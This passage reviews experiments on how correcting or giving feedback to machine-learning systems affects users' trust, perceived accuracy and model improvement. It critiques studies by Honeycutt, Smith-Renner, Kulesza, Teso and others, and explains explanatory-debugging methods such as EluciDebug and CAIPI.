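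Learning only from true successes also lowered the larger model's success rate, to 13%. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where small models succeed more often. The model improved on airline tasks, but its success rate on phone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. These figures come from small tests and three lives for each judge, and real customers may be more or less polite than simulated ones.

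## Experiments in which correcting a system lowered trust

A 2020 face-detection experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues is the best-known evidence that giving feedback lowers a user's trust in a system. People who corrected the detector's mistakes, believing it was learning from them, trusted it less than people who only pointed the mistakes out. The results of three further experiments by the same team leave it unclear what causes this effect and how widely it applies.

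### The face-detection experiment

Each of the 153 participants reviewed 90 images in three rounds. Most images showed people, and the rest showed things such as animals or empty scenery. The researchers drew boxes around the faces and presented them as the work of a face detector. They planted 18 errors, so the detector was right on 80% of the images. Some errors were faces without a box, and others were boxes around things that weren't faces. Depending on the group, the detector's accuracy rose, stayed the same or fell from round to round.

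All participants marked each image as right or wrong. About half did nothing more, and the researchers told them that their answers would be used for quality control. The others also repaired each error by deleting the wrong box or drawing the missing one, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from this between rounds. In fact, the researchers had fixed all the outputs in advance, so the system learned nothing. A real system might have improved after the repairs, and the researchers couldn't then have told whether people were reacting to making repairs or to a better detector.

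The people who repaired errors trusted the detector less (F(1,147) = 7.61, η² = 0.049). F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and would average about 1 if repairing had no effect. η² is the share of the variation in trust that the difference between the groups accounts for, here about 5%. A randomly chosen person who had repaired errors would have a lower trust score than a randomly chosen person from the other group roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

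Those who repaired errors also thought the detector was less accurate (F = 6.99, η² = 0.035). Both effects appeared even when the detector improved from round to round, as it would if the repairs were working.

People in the comparison group also gave feedback, in the form of 90 verdicts each. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding corrections, and a promise that the system will learn from them, to verdicts that people are already giving. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's title that soliciting feedback reduces trust. Testing whether giving verdicts lowers trust would have required a group that looked at the images without judging them.

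Both groups had to look for errors, so noticing them can't by itself explain the difference in trust. Repairing errors is more work than marking them, which could have lowered trust. People who expected the system to learn from their repairs may also have been disappointed when it made another mistake.

### Separating repair from the belief that the system learns

In July 2026, Honeycutt and colleagues published an experiment that separated these two differences. It used the same face-detection task, with accuracy fixed at 80% in every round, and analysed 107 people in four groups. The team collected new data for two groups and reused the data from 2020 for the other two:

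| Task | Told that researchers would check their answers | Told that the system would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Marked each image right or wrong | Data from 2020 | New data |
| Also repaired the errors | New data | Data from 2020 |

Neither repairing errors nor being told that the system would learn had a significant effect on trust. Neither significantly affected estimated accuracy either, although repairing came close (F = 3.71). The paper reports a p-value of 0.050 for that effect, but an F of 3.71 in a group this size corresponds to about 0.057. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if repairing had no effect.

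Repairing had a significant effect only on how people thought the detector had changed. Those who repaired errors were more likely to say at the end that it had got worse (F = 3.95, η² = 0.037). This result is barely significant, because with this many participants F has to be above about 3.93 at the usual 5% level. The team also tested three measures. If repairing affected none of them, and the measures were independent, there would still be about a 14% chance of at least one significant result.

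The abstract makes the broader claim that, in a task with objectively correct answers, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy whether or not the system improved. That describes the 2020 results. The new experiment didn't vary the detector's accuracy, and its tests showed neither effect.

These results don't refute the 2020 finding either. If repairing alone had caused all of the earlier drop in trust, an experiment with 107 people would have had only about a 63% chance of detecting it. Also, half the groups come from the 2020 experiment, so the two sets of results aren't independent.

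Reusing the data also makes it hard to tell whether repairing and the promise of learning have a stronger effect together. The 2020 participants had both or neither, while the new participants had only one. If the new participants were more trusting, for example, that difference could hide a combined effect or be mistaken for one. The comparison between people who repaired errors and people who didn't is safer, because each side contains one old group and one new one.

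The test of belief may also have been weakened because some participants who were told that the system would learn probably doubted that it was learning, which would make any effect of the belief harder to detect. All the participants who were told this rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" at 4.71 out of 7 on average, just above the neutral score of 4.

### Whether repairing makes errors more memorable

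Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors better when they have spent time correcting them, and so overestimate how common errors are. Psychologists call this availability bias, the tendency to judge how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind.

If a reviewer spends three seconds on each of the 90 images, the 18 errors take up 20% of the time. If repairing each error takes another six seconds, the errors take up 43% of the time, although the detector's accuracy hasn't changed.

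This explanation fits the lower accuracy estimates in 2020, but it fits the 2026 results less well. People who repaired errors were more likely to say afterwards that the detector had got worse, but their estimates after each round didn't fall significantly faster than other people's. Across the experiment as a whole, estimates fell between the first and third rounds even though the detector's accuracy never changed, so the work of repairing wasn't the only cause of the decline.

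The 2026 experiments didn't measure memory. Researchers could test its role directly by asking participants afterwards to recall the detector's errors, then checking whether those who had corrected the errors remembered more of them and whether better recall explained their lower trust.

Tiredness could also explain the drop. The University of Florida's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes a study in which richer feedback, such as correcting errors, produced more accurate models, but the people who gave it became bored or fatigued and performed worse over time. A tired participant might give a system a low rating without remembering any more of its errors. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a group that also had to redraw the boxes that were already correct. This group would do more work but would not spend a larger share of it on errors.

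Trust may also have been lower because people felt ignored. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people trusted a leader more when the leader considered their input, but less when the leader ignored it. Someone who redraws a box around one face and then sees the detector miss the next may feel ignored too. But in the 2020 experiment trust was lower even among people whose detector improved, and in the 2026 experiment the promise that the system would learn had no detectable effect, so feeling ignored is probably not the whole explanation.

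### Whether subjective tasks remove the effect

In other research, people preferred systems they could adjust, and some studies found that feedback raised trust. Honeycutt and colleagues noticed that many of these systems dealt with matters of preference. They suggest that correcting an objective mistake, such as a missed face, feels like cleaning up after a faulty system, while giving feedback when there is no single right answer may feel more like teaching the system to think as the user does.

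The researchers explored this idea in two experiments with a naive Bayes classifier that sorted textbook excerpts into computer science and history. The classifier displayed the five words that had counted most towards each label. The researchers gave it realistic weaknesses by training it on only the first 70% of each book. They also reversed the effect of three words, so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted towards history.

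Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 excerpts, and the classifier was right 80% of the time. One group reviewed the outputs for what they thought was quality control. Another corrected the topics and rated how relevant the five words were. A third also changed the list of words, which is feature-level feedback. The researchers told both feedback groups that the classifier would learn between rounds, but again it didn't.

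The first text experiment used online workers, who all saw the excerpts in the same order. The second used computing students and varied the order of the rounds.

| Result | Online workers, fixed order | Students, varied order |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 144 | 94 |
| Effect of feedback on trust | F = 0.85, p = 0.43 | F = 1.51, p = 0.23 |
| Effect of feedback on estimated accuracy | F = 0.95, p = 0.39 | F = 0.87, p = 0.42 |
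| Effect of feedback on the words' rated relevance | F = 0.48, p = 0.62 | F = 0.85, p = 0.43 |
| Change in estimated accuracy over the rounds | Rose, η² = 0.166 | Rose, η² = 0.045 |

None of the effects of feedback was significant, but the experiments could have missed a real one. If changing the words had lowered trust as much as repairing boxes did in 2020, the experiment with online workers would have had roughly a 60% chance of detecting the drop, and the one with students less than 50%. The published figures for the students' trust also imply that this test included all 104 people recruited, although the team excluded ten of them for misjudging too many of the classifier's outputs.

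Participants thought the classifier was becoming more accurate, although its accuracy stayed the same. This happened in every group, including the one that had not been told about any updates, so giving feedback can't be the cause. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people's sense of which words mattered gradually shifted toward the words the classifier relied on. The order of the excerpts may also have contributed, since perceived accuracy rose much less when the researchers varied the order, but the participants were also different.

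These results don't show that subjectivity made the difference. None of the three 2026 experiments found a significant effect on trust, whether people worked with faces or with text. The case for a difference in trust therefore depends on comparing the text experiments with the one from 2020, and the tasks differed in several other ways:

| | Face detection | Text classification |
|---|---|---|
| What the most detailed feedback changed | The output itself | The reasons for the output |
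| Explanation shown | None beyond the box | Five words that counted most |
| Outputs per round | 30 | 15 |
| Average time in the 2026 experiments | 11 minutes | 19 minutes for workers, 24 for students |

Any of these differences could have affected trust. For example, the explanations may have made the classifier's mistakes easier to understand, whereas a box around a tree doesn't show why the detector mistook it for a face. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for subjectivity and that the explanations may have had an effect.

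The text task was also only partly subjective. People may disagree about which five words are most relevant, but every excerpt clearly belonged to one of the two topics, so correcting the topic was as objective as repairing a box. However, choosing the other topic took almost no extra work, unlike redrawing a box around a face. The text experiments therefore can't show whether objective repairs that take more work would have lowered trust there too.

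A better test would use the same images for everyone and change only the question. For example, some people could mark each face, while others choose the part of the image that would make the best portrait. If correcting the system lowered trust only among people who marked faces, subjectivity would be a much more convincing explanation.

Another experiment in which people changed a model's reasons gives some evidence that reliance can fall in text tasks too. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), He, Bharos and Gadiraju asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model that highlighted the words behind its judgment. Participants judged ten reviews, worked through eight practice cases and then judged another ten. During the practice, most of them marked the advice as right or wrong, adjusted the highlights and then learned what they had missed. A control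 group treated the practice cases as ordinary reviews and didn't learn the answers.

After correcting the model, people who first disagreed with its advice switched to it less often, in 28% of cases instead of 34%. Their final decisions also became less accurate, dropping from 67% to 63%, because the model was better at the task than they were. But the changes in reliance didn't differ significantly between the groups, so correcting the model may not have caused them.

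The advice was also right in only half of the practice cases, compared with 80% of the other reviews. Participants who corrected it learned from the answers how often it was wrong, which may have lowered their reliance more than the work of correcting did. He and colleagues also scored the highlights against their own answer key, so the task left less room for opinion than choosing the five most relevant words.

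### When a model asks about its hardest cases

Active learning, in which people usually check the outputs a model is least certain of, can give them a poor impression of the model. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) tested this effect on 605 online workers who thought they were training a program to recognise a breed of dog.

Each person first reviewed 25 images, some heavily blurred, and kept or changed the program's label for each. The program then appeared to update itself for about ten seconds. Finally, the person reviewed another 25 images and rated the program. Everyone's second set included both easy and difficult images. As in the experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, the program was simulated and learned nothing.

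The researchers varied which images people saw during the training. They based the program's confidence in each image on how often people in an earlier study had classified it correctly, and counted anything below 79% as low.

| Images in the training | Labels changed afterwards | Trust afterwards, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| All low confidence | 22% | 3.98 |
| All high confidence | 11% | 4.87 |
| Random mixture | 17% | 4.50 |
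| From low to high confidence | 18% | 4.46 |
| From high to low confidence | 17% | 4.55 |

People who had trained the program on low-confidence images trusted it least and later changed the most labels. They also rated it as more deceptive than did people who had seen only high-confidence images. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the program's confidence, from no display to a map of all the images, but the type of display mattered less than the choice of images.

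This experiment shows that trust depends on which outputs people review. Everyone in it gave the same kind of feedback, so it can't establish whether giving feedback lowers trust. Honeycutt and colleagues still cite it, along with their own experiment, as evidence that people come to distrust a system when they have to correct its objective errors.

Part of the reason is probably that people in the low-confidence group saw more errors. The program's labels were right as often as its confidence implied, so about ten of 25 would be wrong at 60% confidence and two or three at 90%. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeing difficult images from that of seeing more wrong labels.

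The lower trust may also have been better calibrated. Average confidence across the three sets of images was about 78%. If the final images were typical of these sets, about 22% of their labels were wrong, the same share that the low-confidence group changed. The high-confidence group changed half as many, so it probably accepted many wrong labels. These totals don't show whether people changed the right labels, but they are a reason not to treat the higher trust as an improvement.

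To avoid giving a bad impression, a developer could mix in some outputs that the model is confident about. Iuzzolino and colleagues suggest this as a compromise, since a model would learn very little from feedback on only its most certain outputs. The random mixture raised trust by about half a point out of 7 compared with low-confidence images alone. A developer could also tell people that they are seeing the model's hardest cases, but the experiment didn't test this.

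### Evidence from other teams

No independent team appears to have repeated the 2020 comparison between repairing errors and only marking them. A replication would need about 210 people in two groups to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the same size. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) report the opposite effect, but teaching a robot is very different from redrawing boxes.

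The closest follow-up is *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, by Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues. It tested whether the order in which people saw a simulated model's errors affected their trust and the quality of their feedback. The 713 participants saw blurred photos of faces and had six seconds per photo to either confirm the position of the model's box or move it.

In one experiment, 359 people reviewed 40 photos in a single session. The model was right on 60% of the photos overall. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for some people, fell from 80% to 40% for others, and stayed the same for the rest. Average trust was almost identical in the three groups, at 3.06, 3.13 and 3.11 out of 7.

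In the other experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the model had learned from users' feedback in between. Its accuracy was 40%, 60% or 80% in the first session, depending on the group, and 60% for everyone in the second. People whose model had apparently improved from 40% to 60% trusted it no more at the end than those whose model had fallen from 80% to 60%. Their average trust scores were 3.38 and 3.34.

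This agrees with the 2020 result that whether accuracy rose or fell made no detectable difference to trust. It doesn't test whether repairing errors lowers trust, because every participant could move the boxes. The scores were low, but the model was wrong on 40% of the photos, and a group that only marked the errors might have rated it just as poorly.

Pesenti and colleagues also measured agreement by how much each person's final box overlapped with the model's. In the first session, the average overlap was 42% in the group whose model was right on 40% of the photos, 57% in the group whose model was right on 60%, and 70% in the group whose model was right on 80%. In the second session, when the model was equally accurate for everyone, the overlap was between 61% and 63% in all three groups. People therefore adjusted to the model's current performance, even after a supposed update.

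Early errors had a small effect within a single session. When a face was hard to find and the model had misplaced the box, people who had seen most of the errors early agreed with the model less than the other groups. Their average overlap was 19%, compared with 24%. Their answers to the trust questionnaire showed no such difference.

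## Asking for feedback with and without an explanation

Giving feedback can also raise trust. In one of two email-sorting experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues, people who gave feedback to a weak model trusted it more than people who gave none. In the other, with a stronger model, the effect depended on whether people could see the words the model had based each label on.

### How the experiments worked

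The researchers recruited 180 online workers for each experiment and divided them at random into six equal groups. Three groups saw only the model's labels, and three also saw a local explanation, shown as highlighted words. Within each set of three, one group gave no feedback, one gave instance-level feedback and one gave feature-level feedback. Two people in the first experiment didn't complete the surveys, so its results cover 178.

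Both models were naive Bayes classifiers. The weak one was trained on 16 emails and correctly labelled 76.5% of 796 test emails, while the strong one was trained on 200 and correctly labelled 94.4%. Participants in both experiments reviewed the same 20 emails. The weak model mislabelled five of these and the strong model two, so people who gave instance-level feedback confirmed far more labels than they corrected, and the experiments can't separate the effects of confirming and correcting.

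Every participant also told the researchers which sport each email was about, or that they weren't sure. The model didn't receive these answers. In the first experiment, 91% of them were right, 8% were "not sure" and 1% were wrong, so people in every group could spot most of the model's errors. The instance-level groups also gave the model the label, and the feature-level groups gave it three words for each email.

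Neither model changed during the task. The researchers reminded people of this with every email, and said that the model would use their feedback after the last email. They then asked for ratings without showing any new labels, so people couldn't see whether their feedback had worked.

This design separates giving feedback from seeing its results, but it makes the trust ratings ambiguous. Participants rated whether they would trust "this model" with their boss's emails. Those who had given feedback may have been thinking of the improved model they expected, while the others had less reason to imagine a different model.

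### Trust in the weak model

The table shows the share of each group that agreed, at least slightly, that they would trust the model to sort the emails correctly.

| Feedback | Weak model, labels only | Weak model, words highlighted | Strong model, labels only | Strong model, words highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 30% | 90% | 73% |
| Instance-level | 73% | 38% | 70% | 77% |
| Feature-level | 77% | 45% | 63% | 83% |

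With the weak model, feedback raised trust (F = 4.27, p = 0.015), and each kind raised it compared with no feedback. Explanations lowered trust (F = 14.57, p < 0.001). Based on these values, feedback accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust and explanations for about 8%. The rise from feedback was therefore roughly as large as the drop in the 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues among people who corrected a face detector's errors.

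The evidence for the rise in trust is fairly weak, however. Smith-Renner and colleagues had predicted effects only on frustration and expected improvement, and trust was one of five other ratings they analysed. A strict correction for testing seven ratings would require a p-value below about 0.007, and the p-value for the effect of feedback on trust is higher than that.

The effect on frustration is statistically significant (F = 7.92, p ≈ 0.0005). Among people who saw only labels, 50% of those who gave no feedback said using the model would frustrate them, compared with 27% of those who gave instance-level feedback and 23% of those who gave feature-level feedback. Among people who saw the highlighted words, the figures were 73%, 62% and 48%, respectively.

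Explanations raised frustration by a similar amount whether or not people could give feedback. The team had expected this effect mainly when people couldn't do anything about the flaws they saw, but the test for a difference gave an F of 0.06. (The published p-value is 0.094, but an F this small corresponds to about 0.94.) People who could give feedback were less frustrated overall.

The most likely reason is that the highlighted words were poorly chosen. With only eight training emails per sport, many words seem informative by chance. The highlighting method also ignored which sport a word favoured, so an email labelled "baseball" could have hockey words highlighted. When participants named their own three words for each email, 77% of their choices were not among the weaker model's top three, compared with 54% for the strong model.

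The lower trust may therefore have been better calibrated, since the explanations revealed a weakness that people couldn't see from the labels alone. A developer who removed the explanations to raise trust would be hiding that weakness.

Smith-Renner and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how feedback affected perceived accuracy. They report that feature-level feedback lowered people's ratings of the weak model's accuracy compared with no feedback, but in introducing the same results, they say that feedback raised them. The share who agreed that the model could distinguish the two sports was 80% with no feedback, 85% with feature-level feedback and 95% with instance-level feedback. These shares don't reflect how strongly people agreed, so they don't settle the question, but they give little reason to think that feedback made the model seem less accurate.

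### Trust in the strong model

With the strong model, neither feedback (F = 2.59, p = 0.078) nor explanations (F = 2.00, p = 0.159) had a significant overall effect on trust, but their interaction did (F = 5.69, p = 0.004). People who gave feedback were less likely to trust the model than those who gave none if they saw only labels, but slightly more likely to trust it if they saw the highlighted words.

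After correcting for multiple comparisons, the team found only one significant difference between two groups. Among people who saw only labels, those who gave feature-level feedback trusted the model less than those who gave no feedback. In the feedback group, 63% agreed that they would trust it, compared with 90% in the no-feedback group.

In the group that confirmed or corrected the strong model's labels without seeing an explanation, 70% would have trusted the model, compared with 90% in the group that gave no feedback. With 30 people in each group, the 95% interval for this 20-point gap runs from about 0 to 40 points, so the feedback may have lowered trust considerably or hardly at all.

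In their discussion, Smith-Renner and colleagues make a different comparison, writing that asking for feature-level feedback without an explanation lowered trust compared with asking for it with one. The shares differ in that direction, at 63% without an explanation and 83% with one, but the difference was not significant in their tests. The significant result suggests that asking for words can lower trust in a good model when people can't see its reasons. It doesn't establish that showing the reasons would restore trust, although the combined effect of feedback and explanations makes this plausible.

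The team suggests that people may not want to give detailed feedback without knowing why the model needs it or how best to help. The request may also have made people doubt the model. Someone who sees 18 correct labels out of 20 has little reason to doubt it, but may start to when the interface asks 20 times which words it should have used.

Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend that similar systems offer explanations and feedback together. Their trust results support this only for the strong model. People who gave feedback were more likely to trust the strong model if they saw an explanation, but much less likely to trust the weak one. There may be other reasons to explain a weak model, such as helping people give better feedback, but in these experiments feedback improved the models by almost the same amount whether or not people saw an explanation.

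Explanations can also influence the feedback itself. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, compared three ways to request labels from people: without the model's prediction, with the prediction, and with the prediction and an explanation. Explanations helped people calibrate their trust and give richer feedback, but they also took more mental effort and anchored people's judgments to the model's predictions. Everyone in the study labelled examples, so it tested the effect of explanations but not the effect of giving feedback.

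In the email experiments, people were also more likely to choose the model's words when the interface highlighted them. With the weak model, 28% of the words people chose matched the model's when its words were highlighted, compared with 21% when they weren't. With the strong model, the figures were 52% and 40%. People may have recognised some of the extra matching words as useful only after seeing them. But a developer who counts these matches as independent support for the model's reasons will overestimate how much people agree with the model.

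### Expectations of improvement

After the 20 emails, participants rated how well the model would do on another set. The table shows the share who expected it to do better. The figures for the strong model come from charts in *Designing for the Human in the Loop* (Renner, 2020), the first author's dissertation, which describes the same experiments.

| Feedback | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
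| None | 47% | 52% |
| Instance-level | 59% | 52% |
| Feature-level | 76% | 90% |

Only feature-level feedback raised expectations significantly. With the weak model, expectations were significantly higher than with no feedback. With the strong model, they were significantly higher than with either no feedback or instance-level feedback. Some participants who had only confirmed or corrected labels doubted that this was enough. One wrote that telling the model it was wrong was unlikely to make it more accurate unless it also knew how it had made the mistake.

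About half of the people who gave no feedback also expected improvement. In the first experiment, 17 of these 60 people thought the model would learn from its own mistakes, and only 13% gave the correct reason to expect no change, that the model had nothing to learn from. One participant who had given labels in the second experiment thought the machine would learn from each experience as it gained consciousness.

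Explanations had no significant effect on expected improvement in either experiment. The team had predicted that they would increase it, because a person who can explain a mistake can usually learn from it.

The researchers also showed participants some emails and asked how the model would now label them. For an email that the weak model had got wrong earlier, 82% of those who had given feedback thought the model would now get it right, compared with 53% of those who had given none. The kind of feedback made no visible difference to these predictions, although Renner had reasoned that people who gave a label would expect a fix for the same email, while people who gave feedback in words would also expect fixes for similar emails.

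Hardly any participants expected the model to get worse. They predicted a new mistake in only 4 of 712 cases where the model had labelled an email correctly. But a correction can also introduce mistakes in outputs that were right, so users who don't expect this may be surprised by the next version.

Expecting improvement didn't always go with higher trust. Among people who saw only the strong model's labels, 90% of those who gave feature-level feedback expected the model to improve and 63% would have trusted it, compared with 43% and 90% of those who gave no feedback. Someone who thinks a model needs a lot of improvement may be less willing to rely on it now. For the weak model, feature-level feedback raised both expectations and trust, so higher expectations could still explain part of that rise in trust.

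### What the feedback was worth

After the experiments, the team applied each participant's feedback to the model that participant had reviewed and tested the result. They added the instance-level groups' 20 labelled emails to the training set. For the feature-level groups, they raised each chosen word's weight by 20% for the sport the participant had named and lowered it by 20% for the other. The table shows the average accuracy.

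| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| After one person's labels | 83.6% (+7.1 points) | 95.1% (+0.7) |
| After one person's words | 86.2% (+9.7 points) | 95.8% (+1.4) |

Twenty labelled emails more than doubled the weak model's training set but enlarged the strong model's by only a tenth, so they had much less effect on the strong model. It also had fewer errors to remove. Label feedback removed about 30% of the weak model's errors and 13% of the strong model's, while word feedback removed about 41% and 25%, respectively.

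The comparison favours feedback on words partly because it took more work. Each person in a feature-level group supplied about 60 words and named a sport for each set of three, while each person in an instance-level group supplied 20 labels. The researchers also chose the 20% adjustment themselves, and another value could have changed the gain. The results therefore don't show which kind of feedback improves a model more for the same effort.

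These gains make people's higher trust in the weak model look more reasonable if they were rating the model they expected after the update, because their feedback would have removed about a third of its errors. If they were rating the model they had seen, their extra trust had no basis in its performance. Separate questions about the two versions would make the questionnaire clearer.

With the strong model, even feature-level feedback would have corrected only about 11 more of the 796 test emails. Most people who gave this feedback were right to expect an improvement, but few would probably notice one in their own inbox.

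### Comparing the experiments

The email and face-detection experiments seem to contradict each other because researchers describe both as tests of giving feedback. The table compares what the groups did and includes the 2026 experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, who again used systems that never learned.

| Experiment | What everyone did | What only some groups did | Outputs seen after the first supposed update | Effect of feedback on trust |
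|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email sorting, weak model | Told the researchers each email's topic | Gave the model labels or words | None | Raised it |
| Email sorting, strong model | Told the researchers each email's topic | Gave the model labels or words | None | Lower with feature-level feedback and no explanation |
| Face detection, 2020 | Marked each image right or wrong | Repaired errors and believed that the system would learn | 60 images | Lowered it |
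| Face detection, 2026 | Marked each image right or wrong | Repaired errors, believed that the system would learn, or both | 60 images | None detected |
| Text classification, 2026 | Judged each label and rated the highlighted words | Believed that the system would learn from their answers; some also changed the words | 30 excerpts | None detected |

In the email experiments, everyone labelled every email for the researchers. The instance-level groups differed from the no-feedback groups mainly in that they also labelled each email for the model. This added little work, because with only two sports to choose from, picking the right label takes no more effort than marking the model's label as wrong.

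In the 2020 face-detection experiment, by contrast, the people who believed that they were teaching the system also had to do the repair work.

Both results could therefore be true. Suppose being able to teach a system raises trust by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and redrawing boxes lowers it by 0.8. Trust would then rise by 0.5 in an experiment that adds only the chance to teach, and fall by 0.3 in one that adds both.

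The 2026 face-detection experiment weakens this account. If people reliably trusted a system more when they could teach it, believing that the system would learn should have raised their trust, but it had no significant effect.

The results may differ because participants in the face-detection experiments went on to see two more rounds of images, so those who thought they were teaching the detector could see that it was still making mistakes. Participants in the email experiments rated the model before they could see whether it still made mistakes. This difference in timing could also explain why the 2026 text experiments found no rise in trust, even though they too used a naive Bayes classifier, highlighted words and a comparison group that judged every output.

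The email results also count against the idea that trust drops because users are correcting objective errors. Whether a message is about hockey or baseball is about as objective as whether a picture contains a face, and participants almost never got it wrong, yet instance-level feedback raised trust in the weak model. Subjectivity may still matter in other tasks.

A direct test would use the same outputs for everyone and vary these conditions separately:

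- whether a person's answers go to the model or only to the researchers
- whether the person only marks an error or also does the work of repairing it
- whether the person rates the model before or after seeing its next outputs
- whether the interface explains each output.

It would also need a group that judges nothing, since even the no-feedback groups in the email experiments labelled all 20 emails.

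Such a test would need many more participants than any of these experiments had. Showing that an explanation removes a drop in trust as large as the one in 2020 would take about 840 people, four times as many as detecting the drop itself. More are needed because researchers have to measure the drop separately with and without the explanation, using half the participants for each, and then compare two uncertain results.

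## Correcting the model's reasons as well as its answer

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) argues that users should be able to correct a model's reasons directly, because a label doesn't specify what the model should base its prediction on. Users first need an explanation that shows them those reasons.

The form of the explanation determines what the user can correct. The table applies four kinds that Teso and colleagues distinguish to an inbox.

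| What the explanation displays | Example | What the user can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that counted most | "Pitcher" and "tablet" counted towards baseball | How much each word counts |
| Training examples behind the answer | Three similar emails in the baseball folder | A wrong label on one of the three |
| Concepts behind the answer | The email mentions a team and a score | Whether a concept is relevant |
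| A general rule | All emails from one colleague go under baseball | The rule |

### How EluciDebug works

EluciDebug, the program that Kulesza and colleagues built, looks like an email program with a folder for each topic. For each message, it lists the predicted topic and a confidence level. When the user opens a message, a panel shows the reasons for the prediction in two parts. The first is a cloud of the words in the message that the classifier uses. A word's size shows how much more likely the word is in one topic than in the other, and its colour shows which topic it favours. The second is a bar chart of the number of messages in each folder, because the naive Bayes classifier's predictions also depend on how common each topic is.

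Another panel lists every word the classifier uses. It starts with only ten so that the list doesn't overwhelm people. The user can add or remove words, or drag a word's bar up or down to change its importance for a topic. They can also undo these changes or label messages in the usual way.

Dragging a bar changes one number in the classifier's formula for the probability of a word in a topic:

P(word | topic) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

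F is how often the word occurs in the topic's training emails, and p is a smoothing constant, normally 1. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses. Raising p has the same effect as adding imaginary occurrences of the word.

Suppose the ten words occur 40 times in total in each topic, and "goalie" occurs once in the hockey emails and never in the baseball ones. Its probability is (1 + 1) / (10 + 40) = 0.04 for hockey and (1 + 0) / (10 + 40) = 0.02 for baseball, so the word doubles the odds that an email is about hockey. If the user drags the hockey bar up until p is 9, the hockey probability becomes (9 + 1) / (18 + 40) = 0.17, and the word multiplies the odds by 8.6. To get the same result by labeling, the user would have to label hockey emails containing eight more occurrences of "goalie".

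The program keeps p in proportion to F, so later labels don't dilute the change. If new hockey emails raise F for "goalie" from 1 to 3, the program raises p from 9 to 27.

### Comparing EluciDebug with labels alone

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make a program that sorted emails into hockey and baseball as accurate as possible. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version that gave no explanations and accepted only labels. Both versions started with ten labelled emails and 1,185 unlabelled ones. The table gives averages. For a label such as hockey, F1 combines the share of emails labelled hockey that are about hockey with the share of emails about hockey that are labelled hockey. A perfect sorter scores 1.

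| | Full version | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Emails labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | Not possible |
| F1 with the words the program was using | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled emails | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of how the classifier works, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

A different version scores higher in each of the two F1 rows. During the experiment, the labels-only program used just ten words at a time, which left much of the information in 182 labelled emails unused. When the researchers later rebuilt the classifiers with every word, the people who had only labelled emails had the higher scores.

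Correcting words still improved the classifier in fewer actions. Each action in the full version raised F1 by about twice as much as in the labels-only version (0.34 points against 0.16, on a scale of 100), and the labels-only classifiers were never better after the same number of actions. But deciding how much a word should count may take longer than labelling an email. The extra tools also drew people away from labelling. Three users of the full version labelled nothing, while everyone in the labels-only group labelled at least 56 emails.

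The difference in understanding is less certain than the scores suggest. The test asked how a classifier trained on three short messages would sort 12 others, and why. Only people who had used the full version received a chart of the important words with the test. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious link to a topic, which such a chart displays. Few people in either group realised that folder size mattered.

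People rated the full version slightly more helpful, at 4.8 out of 6 compared with 4.3. Kulesza and colleagues don't report a measure of trust. The simpler version neither showed explanations nor let people change words, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing the model's reasons from the benefit of correcting them.

### Turning a corrected reason into training examples

EluciDebug can adjust a word's importance directly because naive Bayes stores a separate probability for each word. A neural network has no such number to adjust. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, get around this with CAIPI, a method that converts the user's correction into extra training examples and so works with any classifier:

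1. The program chooses an unlabelled item, usually one that the model is uncertain about.
2. The model predicts its label.
3. A second program explains the prediction. Teso and Kersting use LIME, which alters the item in many ways, for example by removing words, and fits a simple model to the changes in the classifier's output.
4. The user checks the label and the explanation. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant parts.
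5. For each irrelevant part, the program makes one or more copies of the item with that part altered and the label kept.
6. The program adds the item and any copies to the training set, retrains the model and starts again.

When the label is wrong, CAIPI doesn't ask about the reasons. The copies are only for answers that are right for the wrong reason.

Consider again the colleague who writes about baseball and ends every email with "Sent from my tablet". Suppose a sorter adds the weights of an email's words to −1 and chooses baseball if the total is above 0. "Pitcher" has a weight of 0.5, "tablet" 2, and the other words 0. An email from the colleague about a pitcher scores −1 + 0.5 + 2 = 1.5, which the logistic function turns into an 82% probability of baseball. The label is right, but "tablet" comes first in the explanation, so the user marks that word as irrelevant.

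CAIPI then makes copies that end with "phone", "laptop" or "watch" and labels them all as baseball. Each copy scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which gives a 38% probability of baseball, so the sorter gets it wrong. In an online update, the error on a copy is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, compared with 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 on the original. Each copy therefore raises the weight of "pitcher" more than three times as much as confirming the original would, and doesn't raise the weight of "tablet" at all. As "pitcher" becomes enough to identify baseball, retraining is less likely to give "tablet" a large weight. Using several replacement words makes it less likely that "phone" becomes the next misleading clue.

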